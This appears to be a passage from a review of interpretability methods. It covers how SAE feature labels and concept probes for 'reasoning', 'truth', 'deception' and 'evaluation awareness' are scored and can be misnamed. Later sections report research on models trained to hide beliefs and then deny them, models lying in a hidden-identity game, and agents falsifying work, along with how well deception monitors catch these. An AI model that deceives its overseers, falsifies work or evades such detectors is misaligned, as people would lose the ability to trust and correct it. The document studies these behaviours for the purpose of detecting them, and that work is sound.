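| Collection of texts | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable of the four scores in the study, but it still depended heavily on which examples the researchers drew. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the label's wording changed.

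Some of this variation is expected. A feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub, although the scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text. The ICC will also be low if the features have similar true scores, even when the test is fairly accurate. But someone looking for over-broad labels needs to rank individual features, and these results give little reason to trust a ranking based on one draw.

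Average scores changed much less. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Averages are therefore more dependable than the scores of individual features, but they can mislead because a simple average gives rarely active features the same weight as frequently active ones. Zhang and Wang found that the features contributing most to an SAE's total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. In the typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the activation on each input.

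In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found similar problems in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs. Two of its measures were too unreliable to use, and the others were noisier than researchers had generally assumed.

A low score can be hard to interpret as well. In a small experiment in 2026, an independent researcher labelled 40 features of Gemma 3 27B with three methods, and all three scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. The researcher blamed the choice of examples. The standard method based its labels on each feature's five strongest examples, but the test used the next ten, which often had little to do with the first five. One feature's top three examples were about selling on the website Redbubble, while its lower-ranked examples included a bug-fix note and an article about a bandit.

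That explanation is plausible, but examples ranked sixth to fifteenth are still among a feature's strongest, so some of these features may have no simple pattern to describe. Either way, the labels missed texts that activated the features, so a score near chance does not by itself show that a label is too broad.

### High scores from random networks

If a high score shows that a label describes something a model has learned, labels for a network that has learned nothing should score poorly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights.

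The earlier Gemma comparison used a trained model and a random SAE. In this one, every SAE was trained, but some of the models were random.

The experiment used three kinds of random model. The first had random numbers in place of all the original weights, with the same mean and variance. The second was the same but kept the trained token embeddings. The third was the model before training began. The control kept the trained weights but used a new random embedding for each token every time it appeared, so the model had no consistent information about the text.

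Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, and the control stayed near chance. In small models such as Pythia 70M, the random versions scored lower than the trained version.

The scores were similar, but the features were not. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

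$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "stop" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy was generally lower in the random models, whose features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. It rose in later layers in the trained models, as one would expect if later features were more abstract, but not in the random models.

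The labels for random models may often have been correct, because a random network still carries information about which token it received. "The word *stop*" could be an accurate label for one of its features. The experiment shows that we can't tell from a high average score whether the features reflect anything learned. A broad label could also make a simple feature sound abstract without losing much score. If a feature is active only on the token "stop", the label "commands to end an activity" might still score well when the feature's texts are compared with random ones.

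Supporters of SAEs have accepted the result but disputed how much it means. According to a comment in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, among others, considered the findings valid but partly a product of the labelling method. Heap and colleagues themselves argue only that average scores are not enough to show that SAEs capture what trained models learn, not that SAEs fail to do so.

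### Random features in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

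- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stayed at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could change the threshold for each feature but not the pattern it responded to.

All versions had the same size, starting values, training data and settings. For each of 200 features, GPT-4o mini wrote a label from up to 15 top-activating texts. A second copy then judged 50 activating and 50 random texts, the same balance as in the "stop" example.

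With one common SAE design, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. It also came close on several other measures, including a test of whether changing features could edit facts such as which country a city is in. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests isn't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

However, the soft-frozen features were less random than their name suggests. A vector of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to that direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Training could therefore bring each feature much closer to a useful direction than chance would.

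The encoder matters more for labels because detection depends only on when a feature is active. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn sensible patterns. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the score did fall considerably when the activation patterns were mostly random. But some of these features still scored above 0.7, so a high score alone is not enough reason to accept a label.

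Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They suggest requiring new SAE designs to beat the random versions by a clear margin. The same comparison would help with labels, because a score of 0.8 is more impressive if random features average 0.55 than if they average 0.75.

### One label for 101 features

Better negative texts can show that a label covers too many inputs, but a label may also fit too many features, which McCann calls descriptive collision. In the collection of 722 expert-labelled features, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature.

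McCann measured the problem by asking how much a label helps someone identify a feature. Suppose a person has to guess which of N features a researcher has chosen at random. Identifying it takes log₂ N bits of information, or about 9.5 bits for 722 features. If nₐ features share label a, learning the label reduces the possibilities from N to nₐ, so the label conveys

$$\log_2 N - \log_2 n_a = \log_2 \frac{N}{n_a} \text{ bits}$$

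For "plural nouns", the label on 101 features, this is log₂(722/101), or about 2.8 bits. Distinguishing those 101 features from one another would take the other 6.7 bits.

| Label | Features with this label | Bits conveyed | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 101 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| "promotes singular verbs" | 25 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| "she" | 10 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| Any label used once | 1 | 9.5 | 0 |

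Averaging over all the features gives what McCann calls the resolution of a set of labels:

$$I = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 \frac{N}{n_a}$$

For this collection, the resolution is 6.65 bits, or 70% of the maximum. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to having about seven equally likely features left to choose from after reading the label.

Detection scores can't show that a label is too broad. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test texts, they must get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. The label "plural nouns" could score 0.95 for one feature and the same for many others.

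McCann proposes a discrimination score to fill the gap. It measures whether a label helps a judge tell a feature from its closest neighbours:

1. Find the k features whose activations overlap most with those of feature f.
2. For each neighbour g, choose a text t⁺ that activates f but not g, and a text t⁻ that activates g but not f.
3. Give the judge f's label and have it estimate how likely each text is to activate the feature.
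4. Repeat with several pairs, and count how often t⁺ gets the higher estimate.

If J is the judge's estimate and E(f) is the label, the score is

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\big)$$

Suppose the "stop" feature has a neighbour that is active on "stop" in "bus stop". The label "the word *stop*" fits both texts in every pair, so the judge can only guess, and the score is about 0.5. With the label "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*", the judge should choose correctly every time, for a score of 1.

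McCann estimates that this test, with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. A proposal that needs less compute is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label, which would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to about 0.009. But this penalty depends on exact wording, so changing one label to "nouns in the plural" would remove the penalty for that feature without telling the reader anything more.

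McCann proposed both scores but didn't run a judge on any features, so there is no evidence yet of how labels would perform. A researcher also can't compute the discrimination score for two features that are active on exactly the same texts, because forming pairs requires texts that activate one feature without the other. The score can therefore expose a shared label that ignores differences in when features are active, but it can't separate features that differ only in their layer or their effect on the output.

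This suggests that collision is often a form of over-breadth. If a label has perfect precision and recall for two features, both must be active on exactly the texts it covers. So if two features share a label but are active on different texts, the label must be wrong on some texts for at least one of them, and a sufficiently hard set of negatives would reveal the error. If they are active on the same texts, no description of their inputs can distinguish them, and the label has to mention something other than inputs.

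### Is sharing a label a fault?

The figure of 82.1% probably overstates how often labels would coincide in a random sample of the same size. The collection comes from a project on circuits, and its 15 most common labels, such as "plural subjects", "promotes plural verbs" and "he", all concern grammatical number or gender. Together they cover 326 features, or 45% of the total. This suggests that many of the features came from circuits for making a verb agree with its subject, where researchers would find many features for plural nouns.

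McCann partly accepts this point. Labels conveyed 62% of the maximum information for the Gemma features but 81% for the Pythia features, and McCann attributes most of the difference to the larger number of Gemma features from the same conceptual area.

The problem could still be serious across a whole dictionary. If a million features shared 100,000 labels evenly, each label would cover ten features. McCann expects machine-written labels to match each other at least as often as expert ones do, but this is untested. The expert labels averaged only three words. Longer labels would rarely match word for word even when they meant the same thing, so a fair count would have to group labels by meaning.

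A label may not need to identify a single feature. Every feature has a catalogue number that already does that without explaining anything. Labels are useful because they describe what features have in common. If 101 features all signal to later layers that the subject is plural, "plural nouns" may be the right level of detail for explaining why the model produced "are" instead of "is". For the same reason, *Circuit Tracing* merged three features for "Digital".

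But some of the differences in this collection could matter. Some "plural nouns" features are limited to certain subjects, such as algebra, and the experts' notes describe others that predict particular words, such as "are" and "were". Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have notes that qualify the label with words such as "mostly" or "except". A reader who relied on the label alone might suppress a feature that is active only in algebra and wrongly expect the model to make mistakes with plurals everywhere.

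McCann acknowledges that some collisions may be harmless, for example when a model represents the same concept in several layers as part of one process, and leaves identifying them to later work. Counting the features that share a label isn't enough to identify them, because the count doesn't show whether those features have the same function.

### A test that would settle the matter

The arithmetic shows that the standard scores can miss an over-broad label, and the experiments show that some high-scoring labels have low precision. Neither establishes how common the problem is or how often it matters. One experiment could address both questions:

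1. Draw features at random from a large dictionary, not from circuits for a few tasks, and fix their labels before testing.
2. Write a deliberately broader version of each label, such as "nouns" for "plural nouns".
3. Score both versions on random texts, on similar texts that don't activate the feature, and on texts collected to fit the label. Repeat each test with several draws.
4. Do the same for features from a random model and from an SAE with a frozen encoder.
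5. Find features whose labels mean the same thing. Suppress each feature in turn on the same prompts and compare the effects on the output.

Detection scores for two versions of 1,000 labels, with three sets of 100 texts each, would cost about $35 per draw at the prices that Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024. Finding good similar texts and running the interventions would take more work than the scoring.

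If the broader labels scored as well as the originals on random texts but clearly worse on similar ones, the standard score would fail to detect overly broad labels in practice as well as in theory. If the original labels also had low precision on texts collected to fit them, many published labels would be too broad. A shared label would be a reasonable summary of what its features do if suppressing each of them had the same effect, but if the effects differed, the label would leave out part of the mechanism, even if its detection score were high.

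## High-level names put to the test: "reasoning" features and concept probes

Most of the labels discussed so far name words or topics, such as "stop" or "plural nouns", and a reader can check them against a few texts. Names such as "reasoning", "truth" and "deception" are harder to check, because simpler signs nearly always accompany the processes they refer to. Written reasoning is full of words like "wait" and "therefore", and in most experiments a model lies because its prompt tells it to. A part of the model that responds only to these signs will look like one that responds to the process, until researchers find cases where only one of the two is present.

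### How researchers pick out "reasoning" features

Several studies have found SAE features that are much more active on written reasoning than on other text, and have interpreted them as part of how the model reasons. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested that interpretation. The paper appeared at the ICML 2026 conference as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

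The researchers first chose candidates in the usual way. They took 1,000 texts of written reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in units of the standard deviation s:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

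The researchers took the top 100 features as candidates and repeated this selection for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. One reasoning dataset contained difficult maths problems with worked solutions, and the other contained questions from many fields. For the three main models, the candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04. If activations followed bell curves, a feature with a d of 1 would be more active on the reasoning text in about 76% of random pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning text, so a typical candidate was a useful but imperfect sign of reasoning.

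Ma and colleagues set three conditions for calling a feature a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on ordinary text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic. Choosing features by comparing their activity on reasoning and on other text tests only the first condition.

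### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the reasoning

The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Suppose the activation vector on a piece of reasoning is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here **v**₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as the word "wait". The random vector **g** represents the many ways of wording and ordering the same kind of reasoning. It has an average squared length of 1 and is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The numbers a and b set the size of each part.

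Let λ be the strength of the penalty that keeps an SAE's feature values small. In the simplified model, all k directions are at right angles and the SAE already has a feature for each. The best solution then reduces every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero. The cue survives because all of it lies along one direction. The reasoning is divided among k − 1 directions, so each component has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1). Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length of what survives is at most

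$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let a = b = 1, so the cue and the reasoning contribute equally, and let λ = 0.2. The cue keeps 81% of its squared length. With 100 other directions, the reasoning keeps at most 48%. With 400 it keeps at most 5%, and with 900 at most 0.3%.

This result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a model represented all reasoning with one fixed direction, the same mathematics would imply that the SAE keeps it. The argument therefore shows how a search by contrast could select cues, and Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

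### Two attempts to break the label

The first experiment tested whether a few words could activate a candidate feature in text that contained no reasoning. For each feature, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active, then added them to ordinary text in several ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them throughout, or inserting them with the words that usually come before them. They measured the change in activation with Cohen's d and kept the strongest result for each feature. They counted a d of at least 0.8 as a large effect and anything below 0.2 as no effect.

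The second experiment took up to 20 of the unaffected features from each combination and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. Gemini guessed what the feature responded to and wrote two kinds of text to test the guess:

- **False positives:** text without reasoning that still raised the feature above half its maximum on the original reasoning samples.
- **False negatives:** rewordings of the feature's own top examples that kept the reasoning but brought the activation below 5% of that maximum.

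The search lasted up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three of each. Gemini then used all the evidence to decide whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature.

The table's middle columns give the share of the 100 candidates that responded to added words and, in brackets, the share that showed a large effect. The last column combines both datasets and shows how many of the second experiment's features Gemini confidently attributed to something other than reasoning.

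| Model and layer | Added words, maths | Added words, general questions | Confidently rejected after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 17 | 79% (54%) | 83% (47%) | 37 of 37 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 45% (23%) | 56% (33%) | 37 of 40 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 27 | 75% (38%) | 64% (29%) | 38 of 40 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | 90% (58%) | 79% (46%) | 30 of 30 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 90% (63%) | 78% (47%) | 30 of 30 |
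| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 89% (66%) | 72% (39%) | 31 of 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 77% (46%) | 59% (25%) | 33 of 40 |

Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal style of a set problem, such as "We are given". Ma and colleagues show that a complaint about a noisy coffee machine activates a supposed reasoning feature, while a reworded piece of algebra doesn't.

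The paper's headline range of 45% to 90% makes the results for added words look stronger than they are. That range includes small effects, and taking the best result from several methods makes an effect easier to find. Over the whole table, 74% of candidates showed some effect and 44% showed a large one. The researchers measured each effect against the same text without the added words, so a feature could show a large effect and still be much less active than it is on real reasoning. The experiment shows that particular words contribute to the activation, but they may not account for all of it.

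The search for counterexamples used a stricter standard, counting a false positive only if it reached half the feature's maximum activation. But a persistent search may also find exceptions to good labels. Running it on features with well-established concrete labels would show how often that happens. Both experiments also concern reasoning in the text the model reads. A model can work out an answer without writing any steps, and a feature involved in that process could fail all of these tests.

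### What steering added, and what survives

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with the three highest-ranked features from layer 22, adding each at twice its maximum activation. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
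| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

Two of the features caused large drops in accuracy, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The steering may have disrupted the model's answers in general, and comparing it with steering along random directions of the same strength would help show whether these features had a specific effect. No feature improved accuracy, but this small experiment is weak evidence about what the features normally do.

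If steering a feature makes a model reason at greater length, that is also weak evidence for calling it a "reasoning" feature. Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a feature for "wait" could change the model's style by making it write "wait" more often, even if the feature has no role in checking or revising an answer.

The candidate features distinguish reasoning from ordinary text on average, and narrower labels such as "phrases that introduce a plan" may describe many of them well. The study leaves open whether some features mix cues with aspects of reasoning, or whether models represent reasoning across many features. The evidence is against labeling a single feature "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text.

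### A probe takes its name from its training data

Concept probes face the same problem more directly, because researchers choose the name before training begins. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained "truth" probes in a typical way:

1. Collect statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and mark each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
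2. Run each statement through the model and record the activation vector **h** at the last token of one layer.
3. Subtract the average vector **μ**, and find the weights **w** that best predict the marks.

The probe's estimate that a statement belongs to group 1 is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}}$$

Researchers call **w** a truth direction. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a simpler method, which subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. Both methods use only the activations and the division into two groups. If every true statement in the data were also shorter than every false one, "short statement" would be just as good a name for the direction.

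Researchers have worried about a related problem since before today's language models. A flexible enough classifier can learn almost any division of its training data, so high accuracy may reflect the classifier more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of an earlier language model, ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them, so they defined

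$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the random task}$$

A linear probe and a small neural network scored almost the same on the real task, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random task, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%, so their selectivity, the gap between a probe's real and random scores, was 26.0 and 4.5 points. This is one reason to prefer linear probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the selectivity test after its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, although its other tests suggested the probe was highly selective. Activations carry information about which word the model has read, so success on the random task may not come from the classifier alone.

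*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes control tasks, in which a probe is trained on random labels, as a baseline for probes. But this baseline can't show that a probe's name is misleading. If the true statements in a dataset are always short, a "truth" probe that detects length will easily beat one trained on random labels, because the model does represent length. Researchers have to control for the particular property they suspect.

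*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that predict whether an internal state from a chain of reasoning will help the model when researchers copy it into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes had a higher AUC than these controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, which shows that they detected more than position.

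### "Truth" probes and the form of a sentence

Poulis and colleagues found that a probe can be almost perfectly accurate on the kind of statements it was trained on without tracking truth. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements about cities did almost perfectly on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

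This pattern would make sense if the early probes detected whether a city and a country belong together. A matching pair makes a simple statement true, but adding "not" makes it false, so a probe for matching pairs would get every negated statement wrong. In the middle layers, the probes handled both forms well, so "truth" is a better name there than in the early layers.

"Truth" is too broad a name for many tasks. A probe trained on statements about whether two cities are in the same country had an AUC of only 0.57 on statements that required counting over five cities. A probe trained directly on the counting task reached 0.82, so the information was available, but in a different direction. Adding a question asking whether the statement was correct also changed the direction, making it almost perpendicular to the original for simple factual statements.

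*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports much better results. Its probes generalised well, and it used them to filter out unreliable answers. According to Poulis and colleagues, that success was strongest for logical changes to simple statements and weaker for broad question sets. Both studies therefore fit a narrower name such as "agreement with a known fact", at least in the middle layers. The tests on counting and arithmetic used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may represent truth more uniformly.

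### Lies, role-play and following instructions

A lie detector has to account for what the model is trying to do as well as whether its statement is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes for truth, lies or deception on models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, pairing each character's false answer with the true answer the model gave as an ordinary assistant.

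A probe could pass this version of the test by detecting which prompt was used, because every false answer follows a prompt to play a character and every true answer follows the standard prompt. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. In a separate test, they checked whether the probe tracked correctness or obedience to instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the researchers used the probe to compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format.

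The table gives some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
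| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Almost all the earlier probes scored the wrong answer in the right format higher. The one exception ranked answers the wrong way round in other tests. So these probes detected, in large part, whether the model had followed its instructions. This would also explain some of the failures when the model played a character, since telling the truth goes against an instruction to play a flat-earther.

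Von Klinski and colleagues made the new probe by adding questions to the training data for which the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so that truth and obedience conflicted in some examples. The probe's perfect score on the format test is not surprising, because the researchers designed the training data to separate the two. The result on characters is more informative, because the training data contained no characters. But other confusions probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the format test and two related tests, but its AUC was only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

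### What counts as deception?

The study of characters counts a model playing a flat-earther as lying, because its statements contradict what it says as an ordinary assistant. The researchers chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user sees the same false statement whether or not the model is playing a role. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on research into human-like failures of AI, instead counts open role-play as honest, so a deception probe that flags it has raised a false alarm. The same probe output could therefore count as correct in one study and as an error in the other.

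Gupta and colleagues tested two probes, published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025, on replies that looked deceptive but weren't meant to mislead anyone. In one reply, the model plays an actor rehearsing a scene and recites an invented excuse about a grandmother's surgery. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of the replies that involved sarcasm, a game of giving wrong answers, a counterfactual or a recital. The rate was below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line. One probe flagged 96% of the replies that stated a medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs, and the other flagged 4%.

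No single narrower name fits these differences. Translations and paraphrases preserve the false content, so falsehood alone can't explain the high rates elsewhere. Role-play alone can't either, because both probes raised fewer alarms when the model spoke as an alien. In the paper's example, however, the alien's answer is true, so the probes may respond to a combination of false content and a fictional setting. Gupta and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to other probes or models.

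The word "deception" covers several kinds of behaviour as well. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B while varying the instructions, facts, tokens and layer. The pair of instructions that defined "honest" and "dishonest" accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The researchers then compared probes on ten deception datasets:

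| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| One probe chosen for its general performance | 0.721 |
| The best probe for each dataset, from instructions about a specific kind of deception | 0.797 |

Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. High accuracy on examples like the training data is therefore easy to get, and is weak evidence that "deception" is the right name. The 0.797 is somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose each winner after seeing its results on the dataset. But the largest gain was plausible. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697 on a dataset in which the model knew the facts but was under pressure to lie.

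All these tests used models that researchers had prompted to lie or play a part. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) also used 13 models trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. One translated a sentence into French with feminine word endings, then denied having any information about the user's gender. The models' written reasoning gave evidence that they held the beliefs they denied. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lying, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained lying, where 0.5 is chance. The best of these detectors still worked well when the researchers prompted a model to keep the same secret, which suggests that training had changed how the lie appeared in the activations.

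### Features labelled "deception" in a game of lies

Researchers label SAE features after training, but these labels can fail in a similar way. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game where a player could win by lying about their hidden identity. All 38 models tested in the main version lied at least once.

The researchers then looked at features of Gemma 2 whose machine-written labels related to deception. "Deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most examples of lying, and only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. They also strengthened and weakened more than 100 features related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model still lied about its identity. Weakening a feature for bananas, by contrast, did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

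A feature label such as "deception and betrayal" probably describes the texts another model used to write it, which would include stories and news about deceit. A feature with this label can be active when the model being studied reads about a lie but inactive when it tells one. This problem didn't arise with the banana feature, because stopping a model from mentioning a topic requires only a feature for that topic.

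This study is preliminary. Some models played only twice, and the study doesn't report how often each feature was active in a form that would allow a comparison with honest games. It also found that SAE features without labels could separate replies that carried out an illegal trade from replies that refused. But in a smaller Llama model, the labels of the most distinctive features included "trade execution code patterns" and "quantity fields in structured data". Such features may only have reflected that one group of replies contained a trade.

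### "Evaluation awareness" and the look of a benchmark

Researchers often train probes for evaluation awareness on benchmark questions and real user prompts. Benchmarks tend to have a rigid layout, such as a question with four lettered options, so a probe may learn the layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this by having a language model rewrite user prompts as benchmark questions. The table shows how often two probes for Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

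| Kind of prompt | Standard training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal text standing in for tests | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user prompts | 0% | 0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Making the user prompts sound formal without changing their layout had almost no effect, so "looks like a benchmark" is a much better name for the standard probe. Layout is reasonable evidence of a test, since a person might also take the rewritten prompts for test questions. But a probe that relies on layout will miss a test that looks like ordinary work, even though the wider name would lead a user to expect the probe to detect it.

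The wider name may not fit the second probe either. Its training data included examples of all four kinds, and the informal "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset that gave no sign anyone was being tested. The probe could have done well by learning to recognise each source.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts with the same task and similar style, length and topic, differing only in the wording that suggested a test or a real request. This largely removes the problem of layout, but a probe trained on such pairs might still detect explicit mentions of testing instead of a model's recognition that a situation is artificial.

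### Is a loosely named probe still useful?

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "strong hope" is that a detector could support confident statements about what a model believes, for example that it has no hidden goal. The "weak hope" is that a detector could be one of several tools for finding bad behaviour, even if it responds to something that only tends to accompany lying. They conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach but the weak one is still plausible.

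The weak hope is a good defence of an imprecise name. A smoke alarm that responds to steam is still useful if its owner knows that it does. A probe's users likewise need to know its errors, but error rates measured in one setting may not apply in another. In the tests on trained lying, one probe's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. It still ranked most lies above honest replies, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary text no longer separated them. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had set their threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive replies caught at a 1% false alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

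A probe with a high AUC can also perform poorly at the threshold a monitor would use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsified work had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% on neutral steps, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

Suppose a company checks 100,000 pieces of work, of which 100 are falsified, and the probe has the same rates on them. At the 2% setting, it would catch about 57 of the falsified pieces and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. The probe could still be useful if a second check takes little effort, since the company would review about 2,000 items instead of 100,000. But an alarm would be a poor basis for accusing a model of dishonesty. The company could work this out from the error rates, but not from the name "falsification detector".

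Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe for it. This would improve detection and usually give the probe a more accurate name.

### What would justify a high-level name

A high-level name is justified when the part behaves as that name predicts in cases where narrower names predict something else. The table below lists possible cases for a probe called "deception" and shows whether each name predicts that the probe will be active.

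| Case | "Deception" | "False statement" | "Role-play" | "Breaking an instruction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true but misleading answer | Yes | No | No | No |
| An honest mistake | No | Yes | No | No |
| An actor reciting a false excuse on request | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A correct answer in a forbidden format | No | No | No | Yes |

Researchers would need many varied examples of each case, and would have to define "deception" before seeing the results, because the studies above differ on whether role-play counts. The probe's training data should not include these cases, since a probe can learn to recognise a familiar dataset. Even then, another narrow property nobody has thought of could explain the results, as the unexplained failure in Gemma 4 shows.

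Passing these tests would justify the name for a detector. To say that the part helps produce deception, researchers would also have to change it and see the expected effect. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence about behaviour from evidence about its cause, and cite earlier work on refusals as an example of causal evidence. In that work, researchers removed a single direction from several models, which then stopped refusing harmful requests but scored about the same on general tests.

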